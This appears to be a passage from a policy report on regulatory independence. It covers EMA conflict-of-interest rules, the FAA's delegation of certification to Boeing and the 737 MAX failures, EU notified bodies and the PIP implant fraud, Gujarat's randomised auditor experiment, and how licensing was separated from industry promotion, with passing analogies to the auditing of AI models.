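### The EMA's new grades

The EMA rewrote its rules after the two judgments, and the new rules have applied since May 2025. Each expert declares any interests, and the agency grades the declaration by whether it shows direct interests, indirect interests or none. Working or consulting for a company is a direct interest, as is owning its shares. Running a company's trial is an indirect interest, as is having a close relative who works for a company. Agency staff then decide what the expert may do, based on the kind of interest, when it ended and the role the expert would play.

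For a member of an expert advisory group, EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) sets these limits:

| Tie to a drug company | Current | Ended within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | No EMA work | No work on the company's medicines |
| Consultant on one medicine | No work on that medicine or others for the same condition | No work on that medicine |
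| Investigator in a company trial | No work on that medicine or others for the same condition | No work on that medicine |
| Shares | No EMA work | No limit |
| Grant to the expert's institution | No limit | No limit |
| Close relative with a direct interest | No work on the company's medicines | No limit |

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets stricter rules for people with more power. A committee chair must not have worked for, consulted for or run a trial for a drug company in the past three years. Members must tell the agency as soon as they intend to take a company job, even before signing a contract, and the agency then removes them from all its work.

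The biggest change concerns trial investigators. Under the old rules, an investigator could discuss the drug being tested and had to leave only for the final deliberations and vote. The EMA restricted work on rival products only when there were one or two rivals, and only for people in leading roles. Investigators must now stay out of the discussion as well, for every drug that treats the same condition. Officials no longer have to argue over whether two drugs compete, but the rule also excludes people when a condition has so many treatments that one more would hardly affect the company they work for.

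The EMA's rule on grants is the weakest part of its scheme. A company can fund a professor's research through the university, and the professor can still help assess that company's drug as an ordinary member, unless the money supports joint development work or a trial that falls under another rule. The EMA publishes its experts' declarations and CVs, so outsiders can see these ties, whereas the FDA publishes only the conflicts it has waived. Both agencies depend largely on experts to declare their interests honestly.

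Lawyers writing for Lexis+ expect the Hopveus judgment to cause difficulties in rare diseases, where most of the few qualified experts do some work for industry. EFA (2025), a European federation of allergy and asthma patients' groups, also worries that the EMA will exclude patient representatives because they have told companies what patients need.

When the EMA can't replace a specialist who has a conflict of interest, it can invite them as an expert witness. The witness gives evidence in writing or in the part of the meeting that the company attends, but may not join the discussion or help reach the conclusion. This lets members hear what the specialist knows and lets the company ask questions. However, the witness, who is best able to correct misunderstandings, is absent when members discuss the evidence.

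## Letting manufacturers certify their own products

In American aviation, a manufacturer's own employees make many of the findings its aircraft needs for a licence. Under this system of delegation, one Boeing engineer may write a safety analysis, and another, acting for the FAA, may decide that it meets the rules. The EMA, by contrast, does not let anyone who works for a drug company assess that company's drugs.

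### How the FAA delegates

US law lets the FAA delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*, an aviation reference article, says that some of these designees act as individuals and may be company employees or independent consultants. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which delegates this authority to whole organisations. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) reports that the agency finds organisations more efficient to manage than many individual designees. By 2015 about 80 organisations had this authority, and one aircraft manufacturer was approving about 90 per cent of the design decisions on its own aircraft.

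A company that wants an ODA writes a procedures manual for the FAA to approve and sets up a unit of at least two people. The company selects and pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA when they act for it, according to Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a law firm's guide. They may do only what the manual lists. Depending on the company, this can include approving design changes, finding that a system complies with a regulation, and issuing the airworthiness certificate for a finished aircraft. A manufacturer's unit can't issue the original production certificate.

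The federal regulations in *Organization Designation Authorization* (eCFR, 2005) also forbid unit members to issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself. The company must give members enough authority and prevent conflicting duties or other interference from affecting their work. It must tell the FAA about any condition that could make a product unsafe. The FAA may inspect the company at any time and may suspend or end the authorisation for any reason.

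Every unit member at a manufacturer works for the applicant and may depend on it for promotion. An FDA reviewer with that conflict of interest would have to withdraw.

### Why the FAA accepts this

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do the certification work itself. In 2019 its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's own certification unit (its ODA) had about 1,500 people. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned after the MAX crashes. The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. To replace Boeing's unit one for one, the FAA would have needed an office more than 30 times as large, and it would probably have hired many of the new staff from Boeing.

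The manufacturer's engineers also use the current tools and work on the aircraft every day, an advantage AI developers share when they test their own models. An official who handles several aircraft programmes can't stay as current on each one, and would add little by repeating a routine check of a bracket against a settled standard.

Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate some of their work. The review team thought that extensive delegation did not make flying less safe as long as the regulator stayed involved and supervised it properly. In more than ten years, one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline. That record is hard to reconcile with the view that delegation is reckless, though it doesn't prove that delegation is safe, because pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also contributed to it.

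However, delegation can worsen the shortage that justifies it. Engineers who no longer make findings get out of practice and become less able to tell when a company's finding is wrong. The review team suspected this had happened in the Boeing office, where each aircraft programme had two technical staff, some of them new to the job.

### What MCAS did

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those on the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which tended to make the nose pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

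Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser further at those speeds. MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

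On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record that step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

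### Faults in the engineering

Boeing assumed that if MCAS failed, pilots would recognise the unwanted stabiliser movement within about four seconds and trim the aircraft back into balance after each activation. On that assumption, several activations would be no worse than one.

Boeing's tests didn't match what MCAS could do. For one requirement, Boeing checked how the aircraft handled after the stabiliser had made an unwanted movement for three seconds at 0.2 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees in all. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or 0.81 degrees in the same time, about a third more.

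The probability calculation was also generous. A failure classed as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, must have a probability of no more than one in ten million. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions it can fly in. The system itself could then fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still pass:

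1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The review team thought the one in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and didn't belong in this calculation.

Boeing's written safety analysis covered Revision C of the software, which acted only at high speed. The company added the low-speed values in Revision D and certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team found no documented safety analysis of either later version. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to redo the analysis.

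FAA rules made these mistakes harder to catch. The MAX was an amended version of a design that the agency first certified in 1967, so the review focused on what had changed and what the changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensor had not changed, so nobody had to examine how it would behave when it controlled new software.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, and that the agency's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in existing models. If the FAA had made every compliance finding itself, the guidance would still have been inadequate, and an FAA engineer who followed it might have accepted much of what Boeing approved.

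### What the FAA didn't know

Boeing also kept important facts from the FAA. Most of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in a harsh tone, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and cite internal emails and presentations for the main points.

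In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing included this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four ODA unit members knew of it, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share those documents.

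At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A unit member agreed with the plan.

Training mattered because Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines obliged it to cut at least $1 million from the price of each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

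Within hours of approving its March 2016 redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this didn't learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Even the documents the FAA did receive were little help. Boeing spread the description of MCAS across several of them and sent only a summary of its hazard analysis, too late for officials to influence the design. If the FAA had made every MCAS finding itself but seen only this material, its engineers would still have reviewed a weaker system than the one Boeing was building.

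### How delegation made it worse

The FAA at first kept the review of the main MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing's unit. It also let the unit accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans at the outset, and more later. Boeing employees were deciding whether Boeing's proposals for proving compliance were good enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team did not think this practice was widespread at other companies.

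Some unit members saw the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a unit member raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot. Boeing's test pilots discounted the concerns, and the member didn't take them to the FAA.

Boeing's procedures discouraged members from doing so. A member with a problem first had to try to solve it inside the unit. Members could speak directly to FAA engineers only about technical questions of how to show compliance, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's unit members, 39 per cent of those who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Unhappy members may have been more likely to respond, but the survey was Boeing's own, so the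 company knew about the problem before the FAA certified the MAX.

The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This assumes that officials would have asked for the missing facts. But an FAA engineer wouldn't have depended on Boeing for a salary, and might have pressed harder on the question about the single sensor. Delegation therefore seems to have removed a chance to catch the mistake, although it began with Boeing's assumptions and its failure to disclose them.

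### Decisions the FAA kept

The committee's staff blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. Their best evidence is that FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for the 787, another Boeing airliner. This comes close to showing capture. But the FAA made those decisions itself, so the same managers would still have made them if delegation had ended.

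The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found a similar problem after the crashes. They concluded that during the MAX's recertification, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### The 2020 reform act

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions respond directly to failures on the MAX:

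| Provision | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The FAA approves new unit members at companies that design aircraft or engines | Boeing chose the people who judged its designs |
| Unit members may contact the FAA directly, and the agency assigns them advisers | Concerns stayed inside Boeing |
| Supervisors at airliner manufacturers face civil penalties for interfering with unit members | Members reported undue pressure |
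| Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command | The FAA didn't understand MCAS |
| The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical systems | Boeing expected pilots to react faster than its own test pilot had |

The approval rule covers people selected since 1 January 2022, according to the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*. The FAA published a draft policy on interference in 2022 but did not issue a revised ODA order until October 2025. The order covers interference, direct contact, approval of members, and advisers, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*.

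The duty to disclose is the most valuable of these changes because it applies whether or not the FAA delegates the finding. It also bases what manufacturers must disclose on what a system does. Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it, but under the act that opinion wouldn't excuse them from describing it.

Penalties are probably the weakest safeguard. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle FAA enforcement cases, some of which involved unit members who had acted for Boeing when they should have represented the agency. That is a small sum for a company whose gross profit was nearly $20 billion in 2018. Fining individual supervisors who interfere with unit members may be a better deterrent, but someone has to report the interference first.

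In February 2024, an expert panel required by the act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Three years after the act, the FAA could approve a person's appointment, but Boeing still controlled much of that person's career.

### The door plug and Boeing's authority since

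In January 2024 a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. The panel, called a door plug, filled an exit that the airline didn't need. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed it for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal.

This accident is weak evidence against delegation. FAA inspectors, not Boeing employees, had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019. Inspectors cannot easily find missing bolts in a final inspection once workers have installed the cabin wall. An inspector on the factory floor, or an accurate record of the repair, would have been more useful.

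After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations, including some related to the door plug, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. That month it also began to return some authority to Boeing, and the two issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). By summer 2026 the production limit had risen to 47 a month, according to Funk's (2026) *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

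On 20 July 2026 Boeing resumed issuing the certificates for all its new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) said that its inspectors and Boeing's unit had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, and that FAA staff could now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA was a sensible trial, and it gave better evidence than a promise from Boeing. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had a strong reason to be careful. Similar findings also don't prove that either side found every defect, since both could have missed the same one. In a stronger test, FAA inspectors would have rechecked, without warning, randomly chosen aircraft that Boeing had already passed.

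The trial also covered only finished aircraft. MCAS was a design problem, and an aircraft built exactly to a flawed design would pass a final inspection. Recent design approvals are better evidence of whether the FAA has learned from MCAS. In August 2026 the agency certified the smallest version of the MAX, the MAX 7, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts, and had required changes to the flight-control software and a redesigned engine anti-ice system. The agency approved the largest version, the MAX 10, in October, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

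The FAA was examining the right subjects this time in its review of the MAX-7. But the MAX-7 was the most scrutinised airliner in the world, and Congress was watching, so this review is weak evidence of how the agency will treat a less notorious design.

### Design approvals in Europe

EASA also relies on manufacturers' engineers, but they don't legally act on its behalf. To get EASA's design organisation approval, a European manufacturer must have staff who check each demonstration of compliance independently of the engineers who prepared it. The company then declares that its design complies, and EASA decides which parts of that declaration to verify. An approved company can also approve minor design changes itself.

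The European system makes responsibility clearer because its checkers openly represent the manufacturer, whereas American unit members are supposed to represent the government while working for the company. But manufacturers still pay the European checkers, so the system doesn't remove the financial pressure.

The more useful difference is in how a regulator chooses what to review itself. EASA's level of involvement depends on how novel, complex and critical a part of the design is, and how well the company has performed before. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team couldn't tell how Boeing and the FAA had chosen what to show FAA staff, and pointed out that other authorities had published criteria. MCAS should have counted as novel under such criteria.

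There is little evidence that the European system would have caught the fault. EASA reviewed the MAX before the crashes and accepted the American certification. It had recommended that Boeing submit an analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft, but Boeing kept the analysis internal and never updated it for MCAS. Good criteria for choosing what to examine are of limited use if the company doesn't describe what is new.

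### When delegation is defensible

Delegation makes most sense for routine findings against a settled standard, where another competent engineer would probably reach the same answer. A regulator should decide for itself how dangerous a failure would be, which assumptions about people are acceptable, and what will count as proof, because these decisions determine what the routine work consists of. It should also review any new system that could cause a fatal accident itself, at least until its own engineers understand how the system works. The regulator should reconsider what it has delegated when a design changes, since MCAS became more dangerous after the original plans were in place.

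The company has to disclose everything relevant to those decisions, including unfavorable test results. Employees who make findings on the regulator's behalf need to be able to contact the regulator directly, and the regulator needs a say in their appointment, pay, ranking and dismissal. Private outside certifiers would at least have a different employer, though the manufacturer would usually still pay for their work. Unannounced rechecks of a random sample would show whether these protections worked.

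A regulator must also be able to take back the certification work it delegates. The FAA took back the issuing of airworthiness certificates from Boeing in 2019 and 2022, which was feasible because its inspectors could examine a few dozen finished aircraft a month. Boeing kept its authority over design findings throughout, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for another three years. The FAA had 24 engineers overseeing a unit of 1,500 people, so it could hardly have threatened to do the design work itself.

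## Private certifiers paid by the companies they inspect

A third-party certifier is a private organisation that checks a product or company against a standard, usually for a fee from that company. Its inspectors, unlike Boeing's unit members, don't work for the company they check. But the company usually chooses the certifier and can replace one it finds too strict. The outside auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire under a White House accord could face the same pressure to be lenient.

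### Europe's notified bodies

A company that wants to sell a pacemaker or a breast implant in the European Union hires a notified body, a certifier that a national government has designated for this work and notified to the European Commission. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical files, including the clinical evidence. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the Union. For most high-risk devices, neither the European Medicines Agency nor any other public authority has to give its own approval, so the private certificate works as the licence.

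The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets the current rules on independence. A notified body may not make or sell the devices it assesses, or consult for their manufacturers, and its assessors' pay may not depend on their findings. It sets its own fees but must publish a list of its standard fees. It must audit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once a year. The national authority must check every year that the notified body still meets the conditions for designation.

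A manufacturer can still take its business to another notified body. There were 51 in October 2025, according to MedTech Dive, although not all cover every kind of device.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its files. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

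The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, the private certifier required under EU law. TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined its business records or had its implants tested, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. French officials discovered that PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone gel in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports that unusually many implants had ruptured.

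TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). A German patient, Mrs Schmitt, replied that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. She lost in the lower courts, and Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017).

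The Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national courts to decide whether a notified body owed patients compensation, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) explained.

French and German courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland owed compensation to women with PIP breast implants. A French court ordered TÜV to pay millions of euros in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the order in 2015, so hundreds of women had to return their compensation. France's highest court reopened the matter in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld some claims but dismissed those from women who received their implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*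 (2021). One French court found that a thorough enough inspection could have uncovered the fraud, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. German courts rejected every claim, in more than 240 decisions, and the last became final in 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023).

None of this proves that TÜV inspected PIP leniently to keep its fees. PIP deceived its inspectors, and a public agency that announced its visits and read only the technical files might have missed the industrial gel too. But the payment arrangement may still have discouraged closer checks. The law let TÜV decide how far to look beyond the files, and a notified body that searched warehouses and invoices when it didn't have to would have cost more and annoyed its clients.

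### The 2017 rules and their revision

The PIP case heavily influenced the new device rules, according to Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. The 2017 regulation made several changes that bear directly on what went wrong:

- notified bodies must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years, and test samples;
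- as a general rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row;
- experts from the Commission and other EU countries help national officials assess an organisation before its government designates it;
- for some of the riskiest implants, an independent panel reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

Surprise visits and sample tests would have made PIP's fraud much harder to hide. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. The stricter conditions for designation contributed to a shortage of notified bodies, and the EU has extended the transition to the new rules until 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The shortage does make it harder for manufacturers to pressure a notified body by threatening to leave, because they would have to join another long queue.

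The Commission proposed a revision in December 2025. It would end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would also introduce time limits for assessments, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. As of late November 2026, the full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

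The time limits deserve some caution, because some drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadlines had safety problems. A notified body also has a commercial reason to finish on time that an FDA reviewer doesn't, since it could lose the client by working slowly.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution audits of factories in western India provide much better evidence of how payment affects certifiers. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private auditor. The plants hired and paid the auditors. Each auditor visited a plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

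In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private audit firms, randomly assigning 233 to the new arrangement for 2009 and 2010 and leaving 240 under the old one.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
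|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements | None during the audits until late in the second year | A random 20 per cent of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. They sampled the same pollutants at the same places, so the researchers could compare an auditor's report with what the plant was probably emitting. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

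The old audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the repeat measurements found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Many auditors probably measured nothing, since a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, far more than plants were paying.

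Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by about 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of readings.

Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms wrote down false numbers under the old rules, but they measured properly and reported more pollution at plants where the new rules changed their incentives. The result therefore wasn't due to more honest auditors volunteering for the new scheme.

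About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28 per cent reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

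This result is less secure than the one on false reports. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had a record of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, since the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Accurate audits only change behaviour if the regulator acts on them, and those plants had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of those against readings just above it.

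### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't rank the changes in the new arrangement by effect, because random assignment, pooled payment and repeat checks began together and no group had one without the others. To test every combination of these three and the bonus, the researchers would have needed 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few per group to give reliable estimates.

The changes also probably depend on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, a fixed fee from a pool would go to whichever auditor had a reputation for leniency. Auditors assigned at random but never checked could take the fee and invent the numbers, or accept a bribe. Checks would deter little if an auditor earned more from pleasing clients than it lost if caught. Even a larger experiment might therefore have found that each change did little alone.

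Some separate evidence supports the bonus. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new arrangement, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at control plants after a recent repeat check.

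Gujarat's regulator approved a revised scheme in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials can't pick a friendly one for a particular plant. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, India's government adopted random assignment in national rules in August 2025, but those rules don't require audit reports to be published, and an official's findings override an auditor's when the two conflict.

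The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because someone else can sample the same chimney a few days later. Two experts can honestly disagree about whether a clinical study is good enough, so a second opinion would be less likely to expose a certifier who was trying to please a client.

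### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and some regulators rely on their ratings. Under the "issuer-pays" model, the company that issues a bond pays for its rating, so it can favour the agency that rates it most generously.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest credit rating agencies' ratings are affected when the companies they rate pay them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later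 downgrades. Neither study was an experiment, but both are consistent with agencies favouring paying clients.

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their work up front. An agency that has already been paid has less to lose from giving a poor rating, though it may still want to be hired to rate the issuer's next bond.

### Safeguards that a regulator can adopt separately

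| Safeguard | What it achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can't pick a lenient certifier | The company can bribe the one it gets |
| Pooled payment | The client can't withhold the fee | A low fee may not cover proper tests |
| Repeat checks | A false report may come to light | Checkers may collude, or the judgement may be hard to repeat |
| Rotation | Familiarity has less time to grow | The company may choose another lenient certifier |
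| Ban on consulting for the client | The certifier has no second income to protect | The certification fee is still at stake |
| Liability | The certifier may have to pay for its failures | Victims may wait years, and courts may disagree |

Rotating auditors is probably the weakest of these safeguards on its own. Under Gujarat's old rules, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and dishonest auditors could lose their certificates, yet false reports were routine. A plant that had to change auditors could hire another one with a reputation for leniency.

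Liability gives a certifier a reason to inspect more carefully even when no regulator is watching, but the PIP breast implant case shows how uncertain that threat can be. TÜV won in Germany and lost some claims in France over the same implants, more than a decade after the fraud came to light. A legislature could make the threat more credible by specifying which checks a certifier must make, so that courts would not have to decide this afterwards.

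European device law already requires rotation and surprise visits and bans consulting, but it still lets manufacturers hire their own certifiers. Assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common pool would remove that power. A levy on manufacturers could finance the pool, and a similar levy might fund evaluators of AI models. Random assignment every year would work poorly for complicated products, because each new certifier would have to learn the design from the beginning. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which would let a certifier get to know a product without needing the manufacturer's approval to keep the work.

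## Separating licensing from promotion, politics and accident investigation

Unlike a pacemaker company, which can leave its notified body for a more lenient one, a drug company can't replace the FDA with another American regulator, but governments can still weaken their own licensing bodies. Ministers may want an industry to grow, or want to please a particular company or group of voters. Officials who approved a product may not want to find out that it is dangerous. Rules on officials' shares and later jobs don't address these motives, so legislators have tried to separate licensing from industry promotion, party politics and accident investigation.

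### The FAA's duty to promote aviation

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the FAA to regulate aviation safety and promote aviation's development, according to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*. The two duties are often compatible, since people avoid airlines they think are dangerous. They conflict when a rule would cost airlines money now to prevent a fire that may never happen.

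After a 1988 fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers in holds of that type. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that the benefit didn't justify the cost. On 11 May 1996, a fire broke out in such a hold on ValuJet Flight 592, fed by oxygen generators that a contractor had packed badly. The aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board.

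ValuJet was a new, fast-growing, low-cost airline, the kind that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had a duty to promote aviation, might have hoped for. Three months before the airline's May 1996 crash, FAA staff had suggested requiring it to be certified again. The agency's leaders called the airline safe just after the crash, then grounded it in June.

In October 1996, Congress changed the law to make safety the FAA's highest priority and deleted "promoting" from the agency's duties. The FAA still had to encourage and develop civil aviation, so Vote Smart's *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* overstates the change when it describes the agency as responsible afterwards only for promoting safety. In their report on the bill, U.S. Congress' *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996), the negotiators from the two houses explained that they wanted to address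 a public perception of conflict and didn't intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

In 2003 the FAA began a customer service initiative that treated the companies it regulated as customers, and an airline that disliked an inspector's decision could take it to the inspector's superiors. Critics in Congress blamed this approach for the missed crack inspections at Southwest, and in 2009 the agency announced that its real customers were the flying public. The FAA's space office still licenses rocket launches and has a legal duty to promote them. In its international work, the agency must "promote and achieve global improvements" in the efficiency of air travel as well as its safety, according to the current statute on CustomsMobile.

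The US Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote nuclear reactors and license them. In 1974 Congress abolished it, gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and moved promotion to a different agency. In the EU, the argument has been about which commissioner should oversee the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In September 2014 Jean-Claude Juncker, the incoming president of the European Commission, moved responsibility for medicines from the health commissioner to the industry commissioner. Health groups protested, and he reversed the decision the following month.

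There is no good evidence that splitting an agency or removing promotion from its mandate prevents accidents. American airlines became much safer after 1996, but so did European ones, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX two decades after Congress deleted the word "promoting" from the agency's mandate. A split like the one in American nuclear regulation is still more likely to work, because the people who issue licences no longer answer to a manager who is also supposed to make the industry grow. After the 1996 act, the FAA's staff had the same managers and still got calls from members of Congress who had aircraft factories in their districts.

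### Who can dismiss the regulator

Politicians can influence a licensing body most easily if they can dismiss the person who runs it.

| Arrangement | Example | Who appoints | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | FDA commissioner | The president, with Senate consent | The president, for any reason |
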